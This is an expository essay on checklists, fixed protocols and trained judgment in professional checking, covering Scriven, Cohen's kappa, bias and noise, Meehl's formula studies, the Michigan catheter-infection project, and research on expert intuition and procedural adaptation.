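# Checklists and Standardized Protocols versus Judgment in Professional Checking

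## What a checklist does and how checking is measured

Many professions employ people to check work. A surgical team confirms the patient's identity before the first incision, pilots verify the flap setting before takeoff, an auditor examines a company's accounts, and a programmer reads a colleague's code before it goes into a product. Some checking follows a checklist, a fixed list of items that the checker must confirm one by one. Some follows a protocol, a fixed procedure that specifies what to examine, how, and in what order. The rest depends on judgment, where the checker decides what to examine and what the findings mean. Most professional checking combines these, and people who study it disagree about how much of each to use. The disagreement now extends to AI reviewers, language models that score or criticize work, often against a rubric (a written set of criteria, usually with weights).

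There are several kinds of checklist. The evaluation theorist Michael Scriven (2000), in *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, defines a checklist broadly as a list of things to consider separately in order to perform a task. His simplest case is the laundry list, a memory aid whose order makes no difference. Order does matter in a preflight checklist, because a pilot who reads an instrument before zeroing it gets a wrong reading. Judges and evaluators use what Scriven calls a criteria-of-merit list, of which a rubric is one example. At a barbecue championship in Kansas City, for instance, the judges rate every entry on appearance, tenderness and taste, weighted equally.

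### Three tasks in every check

Anyone checking something has to select what to look at, look at it, and combine the findings into a verdict. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) similarly identifies searching for a defect and deciding whether to reject the item as the two most complex steps in an industrial inspection. *Two-component model of security inspection* (Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger) applies the same two steps to security screening. An airport screener can miss the knife in an X-ray image, or see it and mistake it for a pen. Selecting what to look at is much harder for an auditor, who cannot examine every transaction of a large company, than for a screener, whose bags arrive on a belt.

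A procedure can fix any one of these tasks and leave the others free. When a mechanic examines a used car for a buyer, a printed list of parts (brakes, tires, steering, lights) fixes her selection, but she may examine each part as she likes and form her own opinion of the car. A rule that she must measure tread depth with a gauge at three points across each tire fixes how she examines tires, but not what else she should examine or whether worn tires should put the buyer off. If the garage rejects every car with two serious faults, that rule fixes the verdict, but she can look for faults wherever and however she chooses. Procedures often fix more than one task. The barbecue judges, for example, have no say over the criteria or the weights, but the tasting is left entirely to them.

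So whether to use a checklist is often too coarse a question. Suppose the buyer later finds rust in the floor of the car the mechanic inspected. If the mechanic never lifted the carpet, one more line on her list would probably have led her to find it. If she lifted the carpet but overlooked the rust, she needed better light or a slower method of looking. If she saw the rust and thought it harmless, she needed more experience or a better rule for deciding, not a longer list of parts.

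Checkers can err by passing a real defect (a miss) or by reporting one that does not exist (a false alarm). Efforts to reduce one kind of error can increase the other. For example, See and colleagues note that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much.

### What a list can and cannot do

The simplest use of a checklist is to prompt memory. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023), written for the physicists who plan and check radiation treatment, separates slips from mistakes. Slips happen in tasks that people perform on autopilot, when they are tired, distracted or have too much to remember. Mistakes happen in tasks that need planning and problem-solving, and they come from inexperience, poor judgment or a misreading of the situation. Checklists guard against slips, for example by reminding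 a physicist to confirm that the right patient is on the table, but a physicist who has misunderstood the case can complete every item and still be wrong.

How a checklist works as a reminder depends on when people use it. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a 2023 study protocol, describes two basic modes. In Read-Do mode, the user reads an item, carries it out and moves to the next. In Do-Confirm mode, the user works from memory, then checks the list to make sure nothing was missed. Do-Confirm forces a pause at a chosen moment before an irreversible step.

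Checklists can also make people speak. When one pilot reads an item aloud and the other answers, each hears what the other believes about the state of the aircraft. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, include mutual supervision among the objectives of a cockpit checklist, along with keeping every crew member informed and dividing up the duties. They add that airline managers and government regulators use the checklist for quality control over pilots, which has little to do with the crew's own needs. A written record is useful for quality control, but a checklist can work without one. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, describe the set carried on an Airbus A319, which has no tick boxes and needs no signature.

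Scriven says checklists also reduce the halo effect in tasks that end in a rating. This effect is people's tendency to overrate the rest of a thing when they admire one feature of it. Scoring each quality separately helps, but the first score can still influence the next, so Scriven wants evaluators to think about the order of items even where logic does not require a particular order.

All of this assumes that the checklist contains the right items. Scriven insists that a list of criteria be complete or nearly complete, because a candidate can score well on everything listed and still be poor in some respect the list omits. Conroy and colleagues warn of a related illusion, that everything is fine once the list has been completed. They also warn that having too many lists causes "checklist fatigue" and makes people trust each list less.

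A checklist also cannot supply skill. Catchpole and Russ think of it as a reminder for a motivated user who already knows the task well. An item such as "manual start switch: off" suits that purpose because the user can confirm it at a glance. They contrast it with "empower staff", an item on a widely used American list for preventing catheter infections. A user cannot confirm that item at a glance, and may not be able to confirm it at all. They also doubt that a checklist can create teamwork, because a team must already communicate decently to go through one properly.

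The sociologist Charles Bosk and three colleagues made much the same complaint about hospitals in 2009. Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* reports that they thought the most common error was expecting a checklist to solve a cultural problem. Bosk's example was a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after surgeons gave her an organ of the wrong blood type, despite checklists for verifying blood type.

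### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

Researchers can compare ways of checking by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently different checkers, or one checker on different days, reach the same result. Validity is how closely the result matches the true quality or safety of what is being checked.

A check can be highly reliable but hardly valid. Scriven's example is a shopper who judges a wristwatch by whether it is a genuine Rolex. This check is very reliable because any two competent dealers will agree on the answer. But Scriven holds that Rolexes keep time poorly by modern standards. If he is right, a shopper who knows the watch is genuine still knows little about how well it works. He calls the brand name an indicator of merit rather than a criterion such as accuracy, which is part of what "a good watch" means. Indicators often take less effort to check, but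 they are also easier to fake, and Scriven expects people to fake them once they learn that something important depends on them.

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two checkers agree. It flatters them when most cases are fine, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they have looked. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

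kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how much the checkers agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means they agreed less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two inspectors each pass 90% of cases. If both decided at random at that rate, they would both pass a case 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Kappa is this low because the inspectors mostly fail different cases. Out of 100 cases, they both pass 82, and each fails 10, but only 2 of those failures are the same.

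A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how "chance" is defined. Cohen assumed that each checker guesses at his or her own usual pass rate. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* compares this with a simpler assumption, that each checker tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the same two inspectors get a kappa of (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68. Each figure is correct under its own assumption. Clients usually want to know whether the inspectors can tell bad cases from good ones, and Cohen's version suits that question, but it can make checkers look poor simply because bad cases are rare. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the pass rates.

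### Bias and noise

Kappa applies to verdicts that fall into categories, such as pass and fail. When checkers give a number, such as a score, an estimated cost or a probability of failure, a different calculation connects reliability with validity. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein introduce it with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team is biased: its shots cluster tightly but away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could predict roughly where the next will land. Shots that scatter widely show noise.

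For numerical judgments, bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they spread around that average. The two combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A fixed procedure can be more accurate than expert judgment even if it introduces a bias. In a hypothetical example, experts estimate the repair cost of damaged buildings, in thousands of dollars. Their unaided estimates are right on average but vary a good deal, with a bias of 0 and noise of 10, so their mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. A fixed procedure makes the estimates far more consistent, but it omits something important, which makes them too high on average. The bias is now 6 and the noise is 4, so the mean squared error falls to 6² + 4² = 52.

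That result holds for one checker per building. If nine experts estimate independently and the insurer takes the average, their individual errors partly cancel and the squared noise falls to a ninth. The error of unaided judgment falls to 100/9, about 11. The procedure's error falls only to 36 + 16/9, about 38, because all nine users share the same bias and averaging doesn't reduce it. Three experts are enough to give unaided judgment the lower error (about 33 against 41).

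The advantage of averaging depends heavily on the experts judging independently. Experts who trained together, or who talk before they write down a figure, tend to err in the same direction. If the errors of any two of the nine experts correlate at 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the error of their average rises from 11 to about 38, and the average is no longer more accurate than the procedure.

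Noise is easier to detect than bias. If two experts estimate the cost of the same building, any difference between their estimates reveals noise immediately. Bias can be detected only when the true cost becomes known, and some judgments, such as the quality of an essay, may have no true value. Reliability is therefore much easier to study than validity, and a procedure that improves reliability is easy to oversell. The formula also treats an error of 6 too high the same as an error of 6 too low, whereas an aircraft inspector has good reason to fear a miss more than a false alarm.

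### Recorded compliance, fidelity and box-ticking

What people record can differ from what they do, and three terms help separate the two. Recorded compliance is the share of required checks that the paperwork shows as done. Fidelity is how closely people carried out a check as intended. Box-ticking is recording a check as done without doing it.

In a hypothetical café, staff must open the fridge twice a day, read the thermometer on the middle shelf and tick a sheet. At the end of June the sheet has all 60 ticks, so recorded compliance is 100%. But footage from the kitchen camera shows that staff ticked the sheet 18 times without going near the fridge, which is box-ticking. Another 12 times they felt a milk carton instead of reading the thermometer, which is a check of some kind but not the one the owner wanted. They read the thermometer the other 30 times, so fidelity is 50% by a strict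 standard.

In *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007) measure fidelity by adherence to the plan, which covers both how often people do a task and whether they deliver its content. By this measure, the café staff fell short on frequency, because they went to the fridge only 42 times out of 60, and the 12 who felt the carton fell short on content. Catchpole and Russ similarly distinguish between whether people use a checklist and how they use it, and they doubt that ticks or signatures can show how it was used. People can also tick boxes without thinking about the check when the equipment is in plain view. Scriven relays a pilot's report of flying with colleagues who were intent on getting through the preflight items and inattentive to what the items meant.

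The design of the form makes some difference. Conroy and colleagues recommend that, where practical, the checker write down the actual value, with the permitted limits printed close by, so that a figure outside them stands out. Scientific Update, which trains industrial chemists, likewise advises recording the temperature or pressure of a scrubber, a device that cleans waste gas, instead of ticking a box to confirm that it was running. An employee at the café could still invent temperatures, but that takes some effort, and sixty readings of exactly 4.0 degrees would make most owners suspicious.

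Carroll and colleagues caution that without a measure of fidelity, nobody can tell a bad procedure from a good one that people did not carry out. If the café's milk spoils in July, the owner therefore cannot conclude from that alone that checking twice a day does not work. Either explanation is possible, because half the readings were never taken and the thermometer may be two degrees out.

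## The case for fixed procedure

Supporters of fixed procedures mainly complain that unaided experts combine information badly and forget steps they know well. The evidence for the first complaint is older and much more extensive.

### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will stay out of jail, and a psychologist has his record, test scores and interview notes. She can weigh the material in her head, which Meehl called the clinical method, or put it into a formula based on what happened to earlier prisoners, which he called the statistical method. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same cases, and in none of them did the clinicians clearly predict better than the formula.

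An early example is Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study, in which counselors used test scores, records and interviews to predict students' grades. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues report the results in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* as correlations with the actual grades. In a group of 89 students, the correlation was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for a formula. In another group of 73, it was 0.35 for the counselors and 0.45 for the formula.

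In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl drew on nearly 100 comparisons, and the formula equaled or beat the clinician in almost all of them. Grove and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, which covered 136 comparisons.

William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of those studies, in 2000. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In many studies, neither had much of an advantage. Meehl and his allies count these ties in the formula's favor, because it costs less to run and frees the psychologist for other work.

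The gap is wider in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 17 studies of employers and colleges in which the formula used no information that the experts lacked. Experts' predictions of job performance correlated with actual performance at 0.28, and formulas' predictions at 0.44. Kuncel and colleagues correctly describe this as an improvement of more than 50%, but the difference would feel smaller to an employer than that figure suggests. If the scores follow a bell curve, an expert who compares two random candidates picks the better one about 59% of the time, and the formula about 65%. Formulas also predicted college grades better (0.58 against 0.48), but the two methods did about equally well on other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings predicted much better than the formula.

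Based on this literature, the philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts should sometimes decide their cases with a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the answer, though they grant that finding the formula takes expertise.

Formulas have done less well in recent medical comparisons. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models in predicting patients' outcomes. They looked at discrimination, the chance that a patient who goes on to have the bad outcome received a higher risk estimate than one who does not. The median was 73% for the models and 71% for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favored the model, 35 favored the doctors, and 58 showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, meaning that,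 for example, closer to 20% of the patients they gave a 20% risk had the outcome. But only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies reviewed had a high risk of bias. On this evidence, Meehl's rule that the formula nearly always ties or wins no longer seems reliable for medical prognosis.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A formula fitted to past outcomes has an obvious advantage over an expert who seldom learns how her predictions turned out. More surprisingly, a formula copied from the expert's own judgments also tends to beat her, even though it contains no knowledge she lacks. To build one, a researcher collects perhaps a hundred of her past predictions, works out the weights that best reproduce them, and applies those weights to new cases. Psychologists call this bootstrapping.

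A formula that copies a manager's judgment is more consistent than she is. She may normally give a test score twice the weight of an interview, but the weights shift when a candidate is charming or it is late on Friday. The formula uses her normal weights every time, so it keeps her bias but removes much of her noise.

Researchers describe this with the lens model, which splits an expert's accuracy into parts:

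r = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Here r is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcome, and Re is the same correlation for the best linear formula using the same information. G is how well her usual weights match the formula's, and Rs is how consistently she applies her usual weights. C measures insight, meaning how far her departures from her usual weights pick up something the best formula misses.

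Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7, and her departures contain no insight, so that C is 0. Her predictions then correlate with the outcome at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. A perfectly consistent copy of her would reach 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. She would need a C of about 0.25 to match it. Kuncel and colleagues say that earlier research has usually found C to be zero or very close to it.

The gain in real studies is smaller than in this example. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting stock prices to diagnosing heart disease. The copy beat the person in 42 tasks, but the correlation rose by only 0.07 on average, with gains of 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The figure for experts is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. After correction for measurement error in a slightly smaller set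 of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices. Copying a novice probably helps, but the benefit of copying an experienced judge depends heavily on the statistical method.

Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula usually beats intuition even if it weights every variable equally, as long as each variable counts in the right direction. This matters for checklists and rubrics because few people who write them have the data to calculate ideal weights.

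Meehl allowed an exception, which became known as the broken leg. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are rare. But the exception is narrow. A broken leg is a clear fact with an obvious consequence, whereas experts often override formulas for vaguer reasons, such as a candidate's confident manner. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who may override a formula freely find too many exceptions, and lose more accuracy through the mistaken ones than they gain from the real ones.

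### Forgetting and the Michigan project

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande makes a different argument in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), using a distinction from the philosophers Samuel Gorovitz and Alasdair MacIntyre. They separate errors of ignorance, which happen because nobody knows enough to prevent them, from errors of ineptitude, which happen when people fail to apply knowledge that exists. Gawande thinks that ignorance was medicine's main problem for most of its history, but that the balance has shifted toward ineptitude because doctors now have more to get right than anyone can reliably remember. He thinks more training does little to help, since the people who skip steps are already highly trained. He wants them to use a checklist to catch what they miss. Before writing the book, he had helped develop the World Health Organization's surgical checklist.

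The most famous evidence for this argument concerns central venous catheters, tubes that end in or near the heart. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cite an estimate that these catheters cause 80,000 bloodstream infections a year in American intensive care units (ICUs), and up to 28,000 deaths. Their project in Michigan, known as Keystone, promoted five steps:

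- wash your hands
- use full-barrier precautions while inserting the catheter
- clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoid the femoral site, in the groin, if possible
- take out catheters that the patient no longer needs

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five, so any failure to take them was ineptitude in Gawande's sense.

The study covered 103 ICUs, most of them in Michigan, and followed each for up to 18 months after it adopted the program. Before the program, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Within three months the median was 0, and it stayed there. The mean fell from 7.7 to 2.3, and later to 1.4. After adjustment for hospital size and type, the infection rate at 16 to 18 months was an estimated 66% below its starting level.

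The median can be 0 while infections continue, because a typical unit had only about 450 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, such a unit would average 0.6 infections a quarter and have none in about half of its quarters by chance. The fall in the mean, which is still very large, is better evidence.

The study had no control group because every unit wanted the program and wanted to choose its own starting date, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures. But the fall was at least as steep in the 53 units with complete data, and the people who counted infections were independent of the ICU staff. Pronovost and colleagues add that they knew of no similar fall outside Michigan at the time. Some part of the program therefore very probably reduced infections.

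### What besides the list did the work

Keystone combined a checklist with many other changes. Staff attended training, and each unit assembled a cart with everything needed to insert a catheter. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. Teams discussed on daily rounds whether each catheter could come out, and they received their infection figures every month. The units also adopted a daily goals sheet and a program to improve their safety culture.

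The project also changed the hospitals' supplies. When it began, only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it in the carts. Having a better antiseptic at hand could prevent infections whether or not anyone used the checklist.

The study cannot separate these components. Pronovost and colleagues also lacked the resources to watch staff insert catheters, so they do not know how often anyone took the five steps. In *Interventions to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, Pronovost credits his earlier success in a single surgical ICU to careful measurement, feasible interventions and a change of culture.

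The fullest account of what happened is *Explaining Michigan* (2011), by the sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and four co-authors, including Pronovost himself and Charles Bosk, the sociologist who had complained about hospitals' faith in checklists. *Explaining Michigan* emphasizes social pressure, whereas early publicity had presented Keystone as proof of what a checklist can do. Hospitals joined because others were joining, and staff in different units came to know one another and did not want to fall behind. The project persuaded them that infections were a problem they could solve, rather than an unavoidable result of intensive care. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also say that the project used infection data as "a disciplinary force" and had "hard edges", meaning firm demands behind its friendly manner. They developed this explanation after the event and did not test it against a rival, so it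 is still a theory, though it is well informed and fits what happened next.

England tried to repeat the result in more than 200 ICUs through a program called Matching Michigan. Infections fell, but they fell at a similar rate in units that had not yet joined. In *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) studied the program as a possible case of two common disappointments, in which a program does no better than the existing trend or a promising method works less well when others try it. Many English staff saw the program as an order from above, and units differed widely in their experience of such projects. Of the 19 units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues examined closely, only one truly changed its practices and culture.

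The five steps may still work despite the English result. Infections may have been falling everywhere because units had already adopted the steps, leaving the program little to add. And if only one unit in 19 really changed, the program was mostly not carried out as intended, so its failure is little evidence of what it would have done. But the English result does weaken the simplest reading of Michigan, that a hospital can eliminate infections just by handing out a list. It also shows why the missing control group matters, because without one the English program would have looked like a success too.

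Gawande's argument from forgetting still holds in a more modest form. Trained people do omit steps they know, and when those steps prevent harm, a program that gets people to take them saves lives. Keystone is good evidence for such a program, but weak evidence for the checklist by itself.

### From combining findings to finding them

Meehl's evidence is stronger than Keystone's in one respect, because it isolates a single step, combining findings that someone has already collected. But most checklists govern an earlier step, deciding what to look at.

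The evidence applies directly to procedures that determine the verdict, such as the Apgar score for newborns. A doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, and adds up the points. Meehl's successors would expect that total to be at least as accurate as an overall impression of the same five signs. They would expect the same of a rubric with fixed weights.

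A checklist that only tells people where to look gets much less support. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. If that were true of checking in general, an ordinary checklist would take over the part of the job that people do well and leave them the part they do worse. A used-car mechanic who inspects a printed list of parts but reaches the verdict by judgment would be using a fixed procedure for the wrong step.

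That conclusion also goes too far, because these studies hardly test how people collect information. Much of the information came from aptitude tests, personality questionnaires and standard job simulations, so its collection already followed a procedure. The researchers did not compare experts who searched freely with experts who followed a list, so their results cannot show which group would have found more.

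A 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn shows how experts and formulas can share the work. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features of each slide, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings barely predicted how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the features did predict survival. The formula still needed the pathologists, because rating the features takes training. Consistency alone did not improve the predictions. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, a model that copied the pathologists' overall ratings did no better than the pathologists, because it also copied the wrong weights they gave the features.

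Part of Meehl's explanation may still apply to how inspectors search. An inspector who weighs the same crack differently from one day to the next may also look in different places, and a list would reduce that variation just as fixed weights reduce variation in weighing. This is plausible, but it needs separate evidence from studies that compare ways of searching.

Two differences weaken the analogy. The first is that Meehl's formulas used variables with some known connection to the outcome. Dawes did not need exact weights, but he and Bernard Corrigan stressed in 1974 that someone must first choose the right variables. The five Keystone items met that standard because there was good evidence that each prevented infections. Many checklists are written by committees that never compared the items with results.

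The other difference is that the defects checkers look for are often rare. Every student ends up with a grade, so a formula that predicts grades slightly better on average is the better method. A weld inspector may examine thousands of sound joints to find one bad one, possibly with a fault that nobody has thought to list. Broken-leg exceptions are therefore a much larger part of that job than of predicting grades. However, a checklist leaves its user free to notice things that are not on it, whereas a formula uses only its variables.

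### A procedure that others can inspect

The last argument for fixed procedure is that it is easier to challenge and correct, even if it is no more accurate than judgment. When a written procedure leads to a bad result, other people can read it, find the step that failed and change it for everyone who uses it. An expert who relied on judgment can explain her reasons, but nobody else can be sure that those reasons produced the decision or that she will apply them next time. A rejected job applicant can dispute the weight a formula gave to a test far more easily than an interviewer's view that he was not quite right for the role.

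A written procedure is also easier to teach. Each Keystone unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders. They learned the method through twice-monthly conference calls, coaching and statewide meetings, then taught their colleagues. One excellent doctor's feel for infection risk would be much harder to pass on to 103 units this way.

Kuncel and colleagues argue that experts can update a formula by changing its weights as their understanding changes, and they expect the revised formula to beat the experts' case-by-case judgment. This is their reply to critics who say that fixed procedures go out of date while experts adapt. An employer with too few staff to calculate weights can take them from published research or average the opinions of several experts. Experts still have an important role under this arrangement, but they use their judgment to write the procedure instead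 of deciding each case.

Correcting a procedure requires someone to track its outcomes. Keystone could do this because American hospitals already had a standard definition of a catheter infection and staff trained to count infections. Pronovost and colleagues point out that most other patient-safety problems have nothing comparable. In those areas a hospital can still read its checklists, teach them and revise the wording, but it has no good way to learn which items prevent harm. It can also repeat one mistake on every ward, since all the staff follow the same list.

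## The case for trained judgment

Supporters of trained judgment argue that experts know more than anyone can write down and that no procedure fits every situation. They also worry that written procedures may lead managers to inspect the paperwork instead of the work, and may make checkers feel responsible for completing the form rather than for what they find.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

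The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, developed a well-known account of how people outgrow rules. The US Air Force funded the work, and many of their examples are about pilots. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) starts with the novice, who follows rules about things anyone can recognize without having flown, such as an instrument reading or the angle of the horizon. A competent pilot recognizes patterns, such as being too high on the approach to a runway. The brothers think an instructor can teach these patterns only by pointing out good examples, not by listing their features.

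A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in light of a goal. She ignores the terrain beyond the far end of the runway while she intends to land, but that terrain matters a great deal if she may have to abandon the landing. She still relies on a remembered principle to decide what to do. An expert no longer needs such principles, because she has met so many situations that each brings a suitable response to mind. The last stage, mastery, consists of an expert's moments of complete absorption in the task.

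In this model, checklist items resemble the rules novices depend on. Dreyfus and Dreyfus warn that a sophisticated training aid can improve performance at one stage while keeping the learner from reaching the next. If they are right, an inspector who always works from a list may never develop the judgment to work without it.

Their evidence is mostly people's descriptions of their own learning, including interviews with pilots and a jazz pianist's account of learning to improvise. They distrust laboratory experiments, which they think remove the familiar context that skill depends on, but they cite one from 1972. In it, 22 of 24 people solved a logic puzzle about stamps and envelopes, but only 7 solved an equivalent puzzle that used arbitrary symbols. This result shows that familiarity helps people reason, but it doesn't show that experts work without rules.

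The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts more systematically. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), he, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about one unusual fire each. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. They found signs that the commander had compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander recognized the situation as a familiar type and took the action that normally suited it.

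The interviewers asked about rules and deliberate comparison first, and tried other explanations only when those failed, so they probably did not lead the commanders to this answer. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that people's reports of their own thinking have biases. The researchers also had to infer many of the alternatives, because the commanders rarely felt they were choosing between options. The percentages describe how the commanders made decisions and don't measure how often those decisions were good.

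Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers asked about particular cases and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist adapted from adult medicine would have misled anyone who used it.

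The evidence from the nurses is also the best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training program for newcomers. The nurses' knowledge was unspoken, but other people could put much of it into words. The Dreyfus brothers could answer that reading a description of a cue is different from recognizing it in a sick baby. The pathologists in Einhorn's study did need training to rate the features of a slide. A fair test would give newcomers the experts' cues in writing and see whether they detect as many infections as the experts do. If they still detect fewer after several serious attempts to improve the list, part of the skill probably cannot be written down.

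### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman was an unlikely collaborator for Klein. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but his confidence persisted. He and Klein spent several years on a joint article about expert intuition, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed.

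Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but public information is almost useless for predicting share prices. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as convincing as a skilled one.

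Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

These conditions also limit what we can conclude from Meehl's comparisons. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas beat people in irregular environments, where cues are weak and consistency matters a lot. They know of no study in that tradition that caught clinicians missing a very strong cue that the formula used. But they think machines and formulas also beat people at the other extreme, in highly predictable work where people fail only through lapses of attention. Judgment therefore has its best chance between these extremes, and much routine checklist work, such as confirming a flap setting, is at the predictable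 end.

Experts can meet the conditions for one part of a job but not for another. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges and grain inspectors, but poor performance among court judges and people who select job applicants. He put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with firm figures, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

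Many checkers seldom learn what they missed. Imagine a weld inspector who examines 1,000 joints a year, of which 10 are cracked. She finds seven of the cracked joints and misses three. If only a tenth of missed cracks are later discovered and traced to the inspector, she hears about one of her misses roughly every three years. A colleague who finds only four of the ten hears about one roughly every 20 months. Neither can learn much from so few reports, and both can truthfully say that over 99% of the joints they passed were sound.

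An inspector may learn about her false alarms sooner than her misses, if someone cuts open a rejected joint and finds nothing wrong. If she hears only about her false alarms, she has a reason to become more lenient each year and may mistake the lack of complaints for skill. Long experience is therefore weak evidence that a checker is good at finding rare defects. Employers can supply some of the missing feedback by planting known defects. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and immediately telling the screener about any she misses.

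The people who write procedures need feedback too, but a company can combine the feedback on all its inspectors' work, which individual inspectors cannot do. If it employs 200 people like the weld inspector, it learns of 60 missed cracks a year, which may be enough to show that most were in the same kind of joint.

### When the procedure does not fit

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents and human error, argues that applying a procedure is itself a skill. He describes one view of safety in which the procedure is the best way to do the job, and safety comes from following it. He prefers a second view, in which a procedure is a resource and safety comes from people who can judge when and how to use it. He points out that engineers could automate the items on a before-landing checklist, such as lowering the landing gear, but that no airliner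 had a fully automated one. Landings differ in timing and workload, so someone has to judge when to do each item.

Workers who meet a surprise therefore face what Dekker calls a double bind. People may die whether workers stick to a procedure that no longer fits or depart from it without knowing enough, and others will blame the workers for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. His example of rigid following is the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, where the firefighters who died were the ones who kept carrying their tools, as their organization required.

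Dekker also discusses the airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot favored a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain wanted to go through the smoke and fire checklists and told him not to descend too fast. Dekker thinks the checklists became less relevant as the fire spread, but he grants that the crew could not know how bad it was or whether a shortcut would work. The crash illustrates the dilemma, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the crew did not have time to land safely whatever they did after first smelling smoke.

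Dekker wants organizations to find out why people depart from procedures and to train them to adapt. More pressure to comply makes people wait for stronger evidence before they adapt, which delays their response, but more freedom without training leads to more failed improvisations. An airline could, for instance, teach pilots which tasks to drop first when they have too many.

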